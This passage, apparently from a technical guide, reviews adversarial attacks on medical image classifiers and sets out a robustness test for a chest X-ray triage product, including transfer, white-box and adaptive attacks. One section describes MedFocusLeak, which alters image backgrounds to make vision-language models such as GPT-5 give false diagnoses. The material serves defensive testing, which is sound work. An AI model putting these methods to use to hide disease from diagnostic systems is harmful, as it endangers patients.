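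The researchers conclude that damage to individual tiles accumulates across the slide. The receptor results support the weaker claim that combining tiles does not remove the damage. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, even though the attacker had the system's own encoder. However, SlideChat was right only about half the time before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

The attack also assumed access to the slide after the software had cut it into tiles, which let Wang and colleagues line the pattern up with every tile. An attacker who could alter only the original slide file would have to know where the cuts fall, or find a pattern that works without that knowledge.

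None of these encoders had been fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues trained only the linear classifiers, and SlideChat's image encoder was also frozen. The results are therefore strong evidence about linear probes in pathology, but they are not direct evidence about products built with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

### Surrogates fine-tuned from the same weights

Bortsova and colleagues studied models that start from the same public weights and are then trained for a medical task. They used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, convolutional networks that predate the encoders in the pathology study. They trained each on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, labelling chest X-rays with any of 14 findings or none, and detecting cancer in lymph node tissue. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones.

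In the main experiment, the target and the surrogate learned from the same medical images. The attacker therefore had everything except the target's final weights. With a budget of 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1, the AUCs before and after the attack were:

| Target and surrogate | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from ImageNet, same design | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
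| Both from ImageNet, different designs | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Both from random weights, same design | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Both from random weights, different designs | 0.86 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 |
| Target from ImageNet, surrogate from random weights, same design | 0.94 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.55 | 0.87 → 0.71 |

The AUC of 0.00 in the retinal test means the ranking was almost completely reversed. The researchers achieved this by altering every test image to push it away from its correct label. An attacker who alters one patient's image could not reverse the whole ranking, but could very probably cause the model to get that patient's result wrong.

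Shared ImageNet pretraining made a large difference to attack transfer in retinal images and X-rays. The retinal network pretrained on ImageNet kept an AUC of 0.80 when the surrogate had started from random weights, so the attack needed a surrogate with similar pretraining and did not succeed simply because the network was fragile. Even two networks with different architectures, which cannot share weights, were more alike if both were pretrained on ImageNet.

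In lymph node tissue, by contrast, starting from ImageNet reduced transfer. The AUC after the attack was 0.61, compared with 0.41 without pre-training. Pre-training also did not improve accuracy on clean tissue images, whereas it raised the AUC on clean images by 0.08 for eyes and 0.03 for X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network keeps more of its base model when that model is useful for the new task, and that this makes the network easier to attack from a related surrogate.

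Three image types are too few to establish such a rule. If it holds, it is a concern for a triage product built on a strong X-ray encoder, since the developer presumably chose that encoder because it helps a great deal.

The X-ray figures are averages over all the labels, so they do not show how well the attack would have hidden a pneumothorax. Bortsova and colleagues also computed every perturbation on a surrogate trained on the medical task, never on the unmodified ImageNet network. Their experiment therefore represents a level 2 attacker and does not show how well an attacker with only the base model would have done.

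Newer networks may not be safer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares medical imaging classifiers and reports that 91.1 to 93.4% of attacks transferred successfully between vision transformers, against 72 to 82.4% between convolutional networks. RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP are both vision transformers. These rates alone do not separate the effect of shared pre-training from that of shared design. The study also found that attacks with obvious distortions could succeed about as often as nearly invisible ones, so success rates are hard to interpret without a measure of how visible the attacks are.

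#### FGSM or PGD

The AUCs in the table are averages over FGSM and PGD. Bortsova and colleagues report the two methods separately in their supplement, where FGSM, the simpler one, often transferred slightly better. Between two DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet, for example, FGSM lowered the X-ray AUC to 0.28 and PGD lowered it to 0.30.

Whether FGSM or PGD did more damage depended on the budget. In X-rays, with networks trained from random weights, FGSM did more at 0.01 (an average AUC of 0.61, against 0.65 for PGD), but PGD did more at 0.06 (0.45, against 0.52 for FGSM). The researchers used PGD steps of 0.01 throughout, half the main budget of 0.02, and smaller steps might have changed the comparison.

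Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. Their universal pattern reduced the UNI2-h classifier's accuracy to 12.3%, while FGSM reduced it only to 67.2%. A tester who had run FGSM alone would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do to that model. FGSM takes very little compute, so there is no good reason to run only one of the two methods.

#### Different training images, and fewer of them

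In the main experiment, the attacker had the same images as the target's developer, which is unrealistic for a product trained on private hospital data. To see how much this mattered, Bortsova and colleagues trained surrogates on images from other patients in the same collections. When the surrogate and target had the same design, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on eye images, from 0.48 to 0.56 on X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue images. Halving the surrogate's training set weakened the attack further on eye images and X-rays. On eye images, the AUC reached 0.75, compared with 0.86 without an attack.

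All the networks in that comparison started from random weights. The comparison shows that private data can offer some protection, but a shared public base might reduce that protection.

The last experiment is the closest to a real product. The targets had small training sets of about 3,900 retinal photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 tissue images. The attacker trained surrogates on about ten times as many images, all from other patients. These are the AUCs before and after the attack for networks of the same design:

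| Starting weights of both networks | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.88 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| Random | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.81 → 0.78 |

Keeping the medical data private did almost nothing to protect the retinal network pretrained on ImageNet. With DenseNet-121 and PGD, its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The X-ray network did better, but its advantage over chance still fell by more than half, from 0.19 to 0.08.

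The networks that started from random weights seem almost immune to the attack, but two of them were poor classifiers even without it. The retinal network's AUC was 0.61, too low for a commercial product. The tissue network is better evidence of resistance, because it reached 0.81 on clean images and lost only 0.03 under attack. For eyes and X-rays, a developer with a small dataset can hardly avoid pre-training, which made transfer possible here.

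A modern triage product should do much better than 0.69 on clean images, so its manufacturer cannot use 0.58 to predict how it would perform under attack. The experiment does show that an attacker can do harm without any of the developer's images if the surrogate starts from the same public weights.

Bortsova and colleagues also used a better noise control than Wang and colleagues. Bortsova's group randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which preserves the size of every change but not their arrangement. For networks trained from random weights, the shuffled PGD perturbations left the average AUC at 0.85 for eye images and 0.75 for X-rays, both within 0.01 of the clean value. The unshuffled perturbations lowered it to 0.56 and 0.57.

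### Perturbations made without medical images

Keeping medical data secret can also fail to stop an attacker who has the finished model. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) fine-tuned ImageNet networks to classify skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They then used 100,000 ordinary photographs to compute universal perturbations for these medical models.

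With Inception-v3, the pattern changed the model's answer on about 80% of skin images and 50% of X-rays. Half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia, and the pattern pushed most images towards "normal", so changing the answer on 50% of them meant that the model missed most of the pneumonia cases.

In a second test, Minagi and colleagues tried to make the models answer "normal". Inception-v3 then classified 97.6% of the 540 X-rays as normal. It labelled at most 13 images as pneumonia, so it missed at least 257 of the 270 patients who had it. A ResNet-50 network classified every X-ray as normal. Random patterns of the same strength produced that answer in about 55% of cases.

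Aiming for "pneumonia" was harder. Inception-v3 gave that label to 60.0% of X-rays, and ResNet-50 gave it to 75.3%. Minagi and colleagues point out that the models already labelled about 80% of the ordinary photographs as pneumonia. The algorithm had little to correct on those images, so it learned less about producing that label. This is another reason for the triage product's tester to report missed cases and false alarms separately.

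These results do not measure transfer from a base model to a device, because the attacker computed every gradient on the fine-tuned model's weights, though without any medical images. In the feature-shift notation, this attacker had the adapted encoder's Jacobian, $J'$, while someone with only the public base model has the base encoder's, $J$. Minagi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is not completely black-box. It applies most directly to medical models whose developers publish the adapted weights.

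Another comparison provides only weak evidence about transfer. On an Inception-v3 network trained from random weights, a pattern made from photographs changed the answer on only 22.2% of X-rays, even at twice the strength. The researchers see this as a sign that pre-training causes the vulnerability to patterns made from photographs. But patterns made from real X-rays also became much less effective on that network, changing 45.9% of answers, whereas they had misled the fine-tuned network almost every time. On both networks, patterns made from photographs were about half as effective as those made from X-rays. The network trained from scratch on X-rays may therefore have been harder to mislead with any universal pattern.

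### Models that describe an image in words

Some newer products use an image encoder connected to a language model to answer questions about an image or draft a report. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six such vision-language models without using their weights. The targets included two medical models, MedVLM-R1 and BioMedLlama-Vision, and two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

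The MedFocusLeak attack first has a language model write a wrong but plausible diagnosis. A segmentation program marks the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack changes only the ten largest squares outside it. It adjusts those squares until four public CLIP encoders produce similar features for the image and for a picture that carries the false diagnosis. Another term in the loss shifts the model's attention from the diseased area towards the altered background.

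Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers. It gave high scores to wrong but believable diagnoses and penalised errors such as mistaking an X-ray for an MRI. The attack scored 0.79 on this measure against InternVL, a general open model, and 0.68 against BioMedLlama-Vision. It scored between 0.46 and 0.48 against Gemini and 0.39 against MedVLM-R1 in the tests of individual components. The attack beat five earlier ones, but its margin on GPT-5 is uncertain. It scored 0.408 there on a combined measure of success and image similarity, but the paper gives the best earlier result as 0.225 in one place and 0.33 in another.

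A score of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. In a simpler test on 100 chest X-rays, BioMedLlama-Vision misclassified the attacked images more than 90% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without the model's error rate on the same X-rays before the attack.

The useful finding for the triage product is that general CLIP encoders can serve as surrogates for specialised medical systems. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a shared base, because Ghosh and colleagues did not compare targets derived from the surrogates with otherwise similar targets that were not. Outsiders also cannot establish what the closed models' image encoders were built from.

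Attacks that change only the background also weaken the common reassurance that a perturbation is harmless if it is small enough to leave the lesion intact. A chest X-ray has borders and areas outside the body that radiologists seldom study. Cropping them might remove part of the perturbation, and a tester could easily check whether it does.

### Segmentation models built on SAM

Many medical segmentation models, which outline organs or tumours, derive from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model trained on a very large set of general images. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out to attack models derived from SAM using only the public SAM, without access to the new task, its data or the fine-tuned weights. This is the level 1 attack on a fine-tuned product, and the researchers name medical segmentation as one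 of the applications.

They expected simple feature attacks to work poorly. The fine-tuned model's gradients differ from SAM's, so the direction that most disturbs SAM's features may not be the best one after fine-tuning. Their method first uses ordinary images to find a starting pattern that disturbs SAM on most inputs and can be adapted to a new image in a few more steps. During those steps, it adds noise to the gradients to imitate the unknown changes from fine-tuning, so that the result depends less on SAM's exact weights.

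Xia and colleagues report that the attack works against both SAM and models fine-tuned from it. Their approach would suit the triage product well, since the added noise is meant to imitate $(J'-J)\delta$, the unknown term in the product's feature shift. But SAM was trained on general images, so success against models fine-tuned from it would not show how a chest X-ray encoder behaves.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, looked for a region of harmful perturbations around each image instead of a single one. They found several perturbed versions of the image that disturb SAM's features, kept mixtures of those versions harmful too, and picked one mixture at random. A perturbation from the middle of such a region should be less sensitive to small differences between models.

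Qin and colleagues tested targets with unchanged, lightly adapted and fully fine-tuned SAM encoders, and report an improvement of up to 12.7% over earlier attacks, which is not a failure rate. The five datasets covered subjects such as shadows, camouflaged objects and roads, and none was medical. One part of the method could still be useful for X-rays. Attacks transfer poorly when the target's images look very different from SAM's training images, so the team used 40 of those training images to steer the perturbed image towards the kind of input SAM had learned from.

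### The budgets on one scale

The attacks on medical images allowed changes of very different sizes, but this isn't clear from the published numbers, which are on different scales. Wang and colleagues limit the altered image to values from 0 to 255 and divide ε by 255 when calculating the step size, which confirms that their budget of 20 is in grey levels.

| Study | Budget as published | Grey levels out of 255 | Area altered |
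|---|---|---|---|
| Bortsova and colleagues | 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 2.55 | Whole image |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 16/255 | 16 | Background squares |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 20 | Whole image |
| Minagi and colleagues, X-rays | 4% of the average image's norm | No fixed equivalent | Whole image |

The pathology pattern could change a pixel by up to 20 grey levels, almost eight times the 2.55 that Bortsova and colleagues allowed. Wang and colleagues found that the damage grew steadily with the permitted change, so a pattern limited to 2.55 grey levels would have done less. The 12.3% accuracy and the AUC of 0.31 should therefore not be compared as if the two attacks were equally strong. A change of 2.55 grey levels was already subtly visible on chest X-rays, so a radiologist would very likely notice a change of 20.

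Ghosh and colleagues directly measured how the budget affects their attack. Against the open model Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 0.43 with a budget of 4 grey levels, 0.57 with 8 and 0.74 with 16. They describe the changes as imperceptible, and medical interns rated the image quality above that of two earlier attacks. This rating is weaker evidence than the detection test, in which a radiologist must pick out the altered images. It is especially weak for X-rays, where a change of 16 grey levels in a black border may become visible when someone brightens the image.

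In the study by Minagi and colleagues, the limit for X-rays applies to the total change across the image, measured as a share of the image's overall brightness. Single pixels can change a lot if others change little, so the 4% limit doesn't determine a per-pixel limit. A tester repeating the attack would have to recompute the pattern under a per-pixel limit.

### No measured figure for fine-tuned medical encoders

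None of these teams fine-tuned the weights of a public medical encoder for a clinical task and measured how well perturbations computed on the original encoder worked on the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues used medical encoders but kept them frozen. Bortsova and colleagues fine-tuned their networks, but they started from a model trained on ordinary photographs and attacked from surrogates that had also been trained on the task. Xia and colleagues computed their attack on the base model, but that model was a general one. The transfer experiments in *BAPLE++* concern backdoors, a different threat that also requires the target to use the attacker's prompt.

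Transfer has not been measured for a RAD-DINO model fine-tuned on private X-rays. It could be substantial, because the encoder has already learned from chest X-rays and may need to change less than an ImageNet network did, and a small learning rate would keep it close to the public weights. But in the study by Bortsova and colleagues, the X-ray networks were consistently harder to attack from a related surrogate than the retinal ones, and perturbations must be smaller to go unnoticed in X-rays than in tissue images. These findings don't provide an estimate of transfer, so the manufacturer will have to measure it on its own product.

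## Running the robustness test

A manufacturer testing its own product has both the public encoder and the finished weights, which outside researchers rarely have. It can attack the same X-rays several times, giving the simulated attacker more knowledge each time, to see how much knowledge it takes before the product starts to fail. The procedure for the triage product has seven steps.

| Step | What the tester does | What the result shows |
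|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze the complete product | Which exact version all the figures refer to |
| 2 | Choose the test patients | Sensitivity and specificity without an attack |
| 3 | Add shuffled noise | Damage due only to the size of the change |
| 4 | Add perturbations computed on the unmodified base model | What an attacker can do with a download alone |
| 5 | Add perturbations from surrogates fine-tuned from the same base, with matched and unmatched data | How much medical data helps the attacker, and how much private data protects the product |
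| 6 | Run white-box attacks | The worst case at this perturbation budget |
| 7 | If there is a defence, repeat the attacks with knowledge of it | Whether the defence works once attackers know about it |

### The product and the patients

To freeze the product, the tester keeps everything between the incoming file and the flag unchanged: decoding, intensity windowing, resizing, the network and the threshold. The tester records a hash of every file and runs a few X-rays twice to confirm that the scores match. Attacking the network alone would miss the effects of the earlier stages. For example, windowing turns every value above its upper limit white, so a change to a very bright pixel may never reach the network.

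In the triage product's threat model, the attacker replaces a file before it reaches the product. The tester should therefore add the perturbation to the file and let the product process it as usual. If the file stores whole grey levels from 0 to 255, a budget of 2.55 levels allows a change of only 2. Adding perturbations directly to the network's input is also useful. If this direct attack works and the attack on the file fails, the preprocessing stopped the perturbation, and a better attack on the file may get past it.

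The test should count patients rather than images, because results for two X-rays of the same patient tend to be similar. If 400 X-rays come from 200 patients, two each, and the results for each pair have a correlation of 0.6, they carry about as much information as 250 independent X-rays (400/1.6). The simplest solution is to use one X-ray per patient.

The tester should finalize the list of test patients before running any attack, and none of their images should have been used to train the product or a surrogate. The list needs patients with and without a pneumothorax, including those the product gets wrong without an attack. The tester should report results separately for X-rays that already show a chest tube, because the product may be detecting the tube rather than the pneumothorax.

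### The noise control

Any change to an image may reduce accuracy. To measure this effect, the tester computes the base-model perturbations for step 4, shuffles the pixels within each one, and adds the shuffled versions to the X-rays before testing the unshuffled ones. If sensitivity falls as far with the shuffled noise as with the attack, the product is vulnerable to noise in general.

Resizing can make this comparison unfair, because the product averages about 31 original pixels into one. An attacker can change all 31 in the same direction, so averaging preserves the change, whereas independent random changes mostly cancel out, leaving an average change about 5.6 times smaller (the square root of 31). A tester who perturbs the original file should therefore shuffle blocks of about 6 by 6 pixels instead of single pixels.

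Good performance on images with random noise is not evidence that a model can resist an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

### Perturbations from the base model and from surrogates

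In step 4, the tester attacks the features of the unmodified public encoder at several layers, using random resizing. The tester cannot direct this attack toward a lower pneumothorax score, and some perturbations may raise the score, so the tester should record every change in the fine-tuned model's answer, in either direction.

Step 5 needs at least two surrogates. The developer trains the *matched* surrogate on the product's own training images, with the same settings but new random starting values for the output layer. It represents an insider, or any attacker if the developer used only public data. The *unmatched* surrogate starts from the same encoder but is trained on public X-rays. If attacks built on the matched surrogate do much more damage, keeping the hospital data private offers some protection. Bortsova and colleagues recommend simulating several such differences between surrogate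 and target to get a realistic estimate.

An outsider may not know whether the developer used LoRA or full fine-tuning, so it makes sense to train a surrogate of each kind. Carlini and colleagues advise computing perturbations that each make several surrogates misclassify the image with high confidence, since these are more likely to transfer.

Attack software can spoil this step without warning. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) reports that AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, returns the original image when it cannot fool the model it is attacking. This is harmless in a white-box test, but in a transfer test the tester would send unaltered X-rays to the product and count them as failed attacks. The paper also reports that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries returned the last image they computed, even if an earlier one had worked. For transfer,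 the tester should save the image with the highest loss on the surrogate, whether or not it fooled the surrogate.

### Why the white-box attack is necessary

In step 6, the tester computes gradients through the product's own preprocessing and weights. The attack will probably succeed on almost every X-ray if the network has no defence. The result is still useful because it shows what would happen if the weights leaked, and it confirms that the attack software works.

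Transfer tests cannot replace the white-box attack. A perturbation from a surrogate may fail either because the product is robust or because the surrogate was a poor copy, and the test result doesn't show which. In the three-pixel example, the heavily changed encoder withstood the base model's perturbation but failed against one computed on its own weights. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to attackers with less knowledge, but not the reverse.

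"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" allows a defender to keep some information secret, as long as it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it through queries. The triage product's weights are a poor secret by this standard because replacing them would mean retraining and revalidating the product, and someone who can query it may be able to train an approximate copy.

The white-box attack cannot replace the transfer tests either, because only they show how much protection the secret weights provide.

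### Carlini's rules for a credible attack

Carlini and colleagues wrote their rules for researchers who claim to have a defence, but most apply to any robustness test. They start from the fact that one successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, while a failed attack may only mean that the tester attacked badly. Testers should therefore try their hardest to break their own product.

The tester should first define a precise threat model that assumes the attacker knows how the product works. The test then needs a strong attack, and FGSM alone is too weak. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little, so at least one attack should work without gradients.

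The tester also has to show that the attack has finished its search. One check is to double the number of steps, for example from 100 to 200, and see whether more attacks succeed. If they do, 100 steps were too few. Starting from at least 10 random points near the original image also helps.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result for each image across all the attacks, instead of an average for each attack. Suppose PGD hides the pneumothorax from the model in 350 X-rays, and a query attack hides it in 30, including 4 on which PGD failed. An attacker who can use both can then hide it in 354. This is the right count for a white-box attacker, who can check each perturbation before using it. It overstates what a transfer attacker can do with one attempt per patient, because that attacker cannot know which surrogate will work, so the tester should report the results for each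 surrogate separately.

Finally, the test report should give accuracy without an attack, a curve of results at increasing attack budgets, and all the settings used for each attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a recipe, because a useless defence could satisfy every item while some of the strongest defences do not.

### What AutoAttack runs

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which is designed to need no tuning by the tester. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

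| Attack | How it works | Standard length |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the usual training loss | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | PGD towards chosen wrong classes, with a different loss | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Uses gradients to search for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Random search using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

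APGD differs from ordinary PGD mainly in how it sets its step size. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped increasing, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

Croce and Hein tested 49 models with published defences, and all but one were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported. Running several attacks mattered because any one of them could fail badly. One classifier of small photographs was 89.48% accurate under APGD-CE but 0.00% accurate under targeted APGD-DLR.

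#### Using AutoAttack on a yes-or-no device

The standard version does not fit the triage product. The DLR loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A product with two possible answers has no third score, and the targeted version also needs a fourth.

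The tester can instead run APGD directly on the product's raw score, lowering it for patients with a pneumothorax and raising it for those without. The other three attacks still work, though FAB has one wrong class to target instead of nine. These attacks need one score per class, so the tester supplies 0 for "no pneumothorax" and $z - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ for "pneumothorax", where $z$ is the raw score and $t$ is the threshold. The second score is $z$ at a threshold of 0.5 and $z + 0.85$ at 0.3, where omitting the correction would mean attacking the wrong threshold. A tester who makes these changes should describe them, because saying only "we ran AutoAttack" would be misleading.

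#### The accepted minimum in 2026

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and it is still used that way. RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust image classifiers, uses it as its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Testing with AutoAttack is a convention among researchers who mostly study photographs, and none of the medical device rules requires it. Dong and colleagues found no unified way of measuring defences in medical imaging.

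Researchers disagree about whether the minimum is enough. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of testing methods, calls the status of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't show how close it came to the worst case. They compared ten ImageNet models under a per-pixel limit, and every model moved at least two places in the ranking when they changed the budget from the one RobustBench uses.

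Their alternative looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If $d(x)$ is the smallest successful change for X-ray $x$, then the sensitivity at any budget ε is the share of diseased X-rays with $d(x)$ greater than ε. One set of attacks therefore gives the sensitivity at every budget, which is useful if a product's budget may change after an observer study. When the change to each pixel was limited, their combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defended models.

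For the triage product, a reasonable minimum is the adapted AutoAttack plus a curve over several budgets. Shortened versions are acceptable for trial runs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, used a quarter of the test images and cut the steps from 100 to 40, and it reported accuracy about 0.5% too high as a result. That 0.5% was measured on small photographs, so the final test should use the full version.

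### False robustness from unusable gradients

A network can seem robust because the attack has no useful gradient to follow, which is called *gradient masking*. Harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker may find them another way.

The three-pixel classifier from the first section shows how this happens. Its raw score was 0.3, and a change of 0.1 per pixel made it miss the disease. If the developer multiplies all its weights and its constant by 100, every yes-or-no answer stays the same, but the raw score becomes 30. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-\sigma(30)$, which is about $10^{-13}$. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds $\sigma(30)$ to 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD never changes the image, even though the same 0.1 change per pixel would still lower the score to −30. PGD can find that change if it attacks the raw score instead of the loss.

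Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially. They list five signs of the problem:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM beats PGD | Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step |
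| A query or transfer attack beats the white-box attack | A white-box attacker could use the same perturbation |
| An attack with no limit on the budget sometimes fails | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random noise succeeds where the gradient attack fails | The gradient attack has missed an easy perturbation |
| A larger budget does not increase success | It includes every perturbation that the smaller budget allows |

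Suppose the triage product still detects 312 of 400 cases under the base-model perturbations and 340 under the white-box attack. A white-box attacker can also use the base model's perturbations, so the true white-box figure is at most 312. The tester should look at the X-rays on which only the transfer attack worked and find out why the gradients failed there. Croce and Hein report a real case in which a defended classifier was right on 79.28% of images both without an attack and under FAB, but on only 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

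A medical product may have this problem even if nobody tried to defend it. Rounding to whole grey levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and windowing has no gradient outside its range. Athalye and colleagues run such steps normally but ignore them when computing the gradient. If $g$ is the preprocessing step and $f$ is the network, they approximate the gradient of $f(g(x))$ by the gradient of $f$ at the point $g(x)$. This works when $g(x)$ is close to $x$, as it is with rounding. When the preprocessing is random, they average the gradient over many random draws.

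Finding none of the five signs does not prove that the gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues said the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against the common practice of treating it as conclusive. Pintor and colleagues offer more direct checks. One is whether the gradient is zero or produces an error. Another is whether the best loss improved over the last 10 steps by more than 1% of its total change. If it did, the attack stopped too early.

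### Attacking a product that has a defence

If the manufacturer adds a defence, the tester repeats the attacks on the complete product with the defence switched on. The simulated attacker must know about the defence and try to get past it. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in testing a defence against attackers who do not do this.

Suppose the product has a filter that rejects suspicious images. An ordinary white-box attack might hide the pneumothorax but trigger the filter. An adaptive attack tries to lower both the pneumothorax score and the filter's suspicion score, and succeeds only if the product accepts the image and misses the disease. The tester should count rejected X-rays separately, since a patient whose X-ray is rejected may also wait longer.

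It also helps to switch the defence off and repeat the attack. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is blocking it, so the tester cannot credit the defence with the result.

### Success rates without a baseline

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* shows that an attack's success rate can be misleading without accuracy on clean images. The study tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on chest X-rays and images of tissue, skin and retinas. The researchers used seven attacks: FGSM, PGD, four other iterative variants of FGSM, and an ensemble attack that combines the gradients of several networks. They ran the attacks at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, for a total of 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, surrogate, target and attack.

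They compared the success rate with three measures of how much each attack changed the image: the total size of the change, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, and SSIM, an index of how similar two images look. The three image measures were strongly correlated with each other, at 0.87 or more in absolute value. The first two had to be, because for images of a fixed size each can be calculated from the other. The success rate was almost unrelated to any of them, and the strongest correlation was −0.11.

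The researchers conclude that testers should not rely on the success rate alone. That is good advice, but the lack of correlation probably has a simpler cause. The networks had been trained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned for the medical tasks. The study counts an attack as successful if the network's answer is wrong afterwards, and a network that never learned the task would get most images wrong without any attack. The paper does not report accuracy on clean images.

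The results fit this explanation. When the budget grew 16-fold, the success rate of transfer attacks between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%, and an almost flat curve is one of the warning signs in the table above. Vision transformers "failed" on 100% of chest X-rays, even when the perturbations were computed on another network. The study's high transfer rates between vision transformers are therefore not reliable evidence that perturbations transfer.

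The ensemble attack also seems to have had an unfair advantage, because it combined the gradients of all the networks in a family, apparently including the target. It succeeded 92.3% of the time in what the study calls the black-box setting, compared with about 81% for the other attacks. For the triage product, the tester can supply the missing baseline by reporting how many X-rays the product classified correctly before the attack and how many of those it then got wrong.

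### A worked test with 400 patients

Suppose the manufacturer tests the triage product on 400 patients with a pneumothorax, one X-ray each, with an attack budget of 2.55 grey levels. All the counts are invented. The surrogate was trained on public X-rays. The white-box row includes only X-rays that stayed flagged under every white-box attack.

| Condition | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Drop beyond noise |
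|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 368 | 92.0% | 88.9 to 94.3% | – |
| Shuffled noise | 366 | 91.5% | 88.4 to 93.9% | – |
| Base-model perturbation | 312 | 78.0% | 73.7 to 81.8% | 13.5 points |
| Same-base surrogate | 184 | 46.0% | 41.2 to 50.9% | 45.5 points |
| White-box | 16 | 4.0% | 2.5 to 6.4% | 87.5 points |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for percentages near 0 or 100. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ patients, with $k = 1.96$, the limits are

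$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{k^2}{n}}$$

The drops need a different calculation because the same patients appear in every row. Let $b$ be the number of patients the product detected with noise but missed under attack, and $c$ the number it missed with noise but detected under attack. The drop is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

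$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the base-model perturbation made the fine-tuned model miss 60 cases it had detected and detect 6 it had missed, the drop is 54/400, or 13.5 percentage points, with an interval of 9.7 to 17.3 points. Treating the rows as separate groups of patients would give a wider interval, 8.6 to 18.4 points.

#### What each figure supports

The clean result supports a claim of about 92% sensitivity for similar patients at this threshold, but it doesn't measure how the model performs under attack. The noise result shows that random changes of this size do little harm. If noise made the model miss 5 cases it had caught and catch 3 it had missed, sensitivity drops by 0.5 points from the clean result, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.9. This result doesn't cover blur, patient movement or scanner faults, which the manufacturer did not test.

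The base-model result shows that someone with only the public encoder can hide some cases from the product. The product may detect fewer than 78% of cases under such attacks, because a different attack on the same encoder might hide more.

The surrogate result is the most relevant to the most likely kind of attacker. The product detected 366 cases with noise and half as many with the surrogate's perturbations, so an attacker who targets a patient the product would normally flag has about a 50% chance of hiding the disease. The manufacturer therefore could not honestly claim that keeping the weights secret makes the product safe.

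The white-box result shows that the product has almost no resistance of its own at this budget. A stronger attack might hide the 16 remaining cases too. This attack needs the weights, so it would be wrong to tell customers that any outsider can hide 96% of cases. The 42-point gap between the surrogate and white-box results is the protection that keeping the weights secret provided against this surrogate, and a better surrogate would narrow it.

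#### Missed findings and false alarms

In a hospital that sees 200 patients with a pneumothorax a year, the product would miss about 16 without attacks and about 108 if someone altered all 200 X-rays using the surrogate. If an attacker altered only one X-ray, any harm would fall on that patient, and the expected number of misses would rise from 16 to about 16.5, which nobody would notice in the annual statistics.

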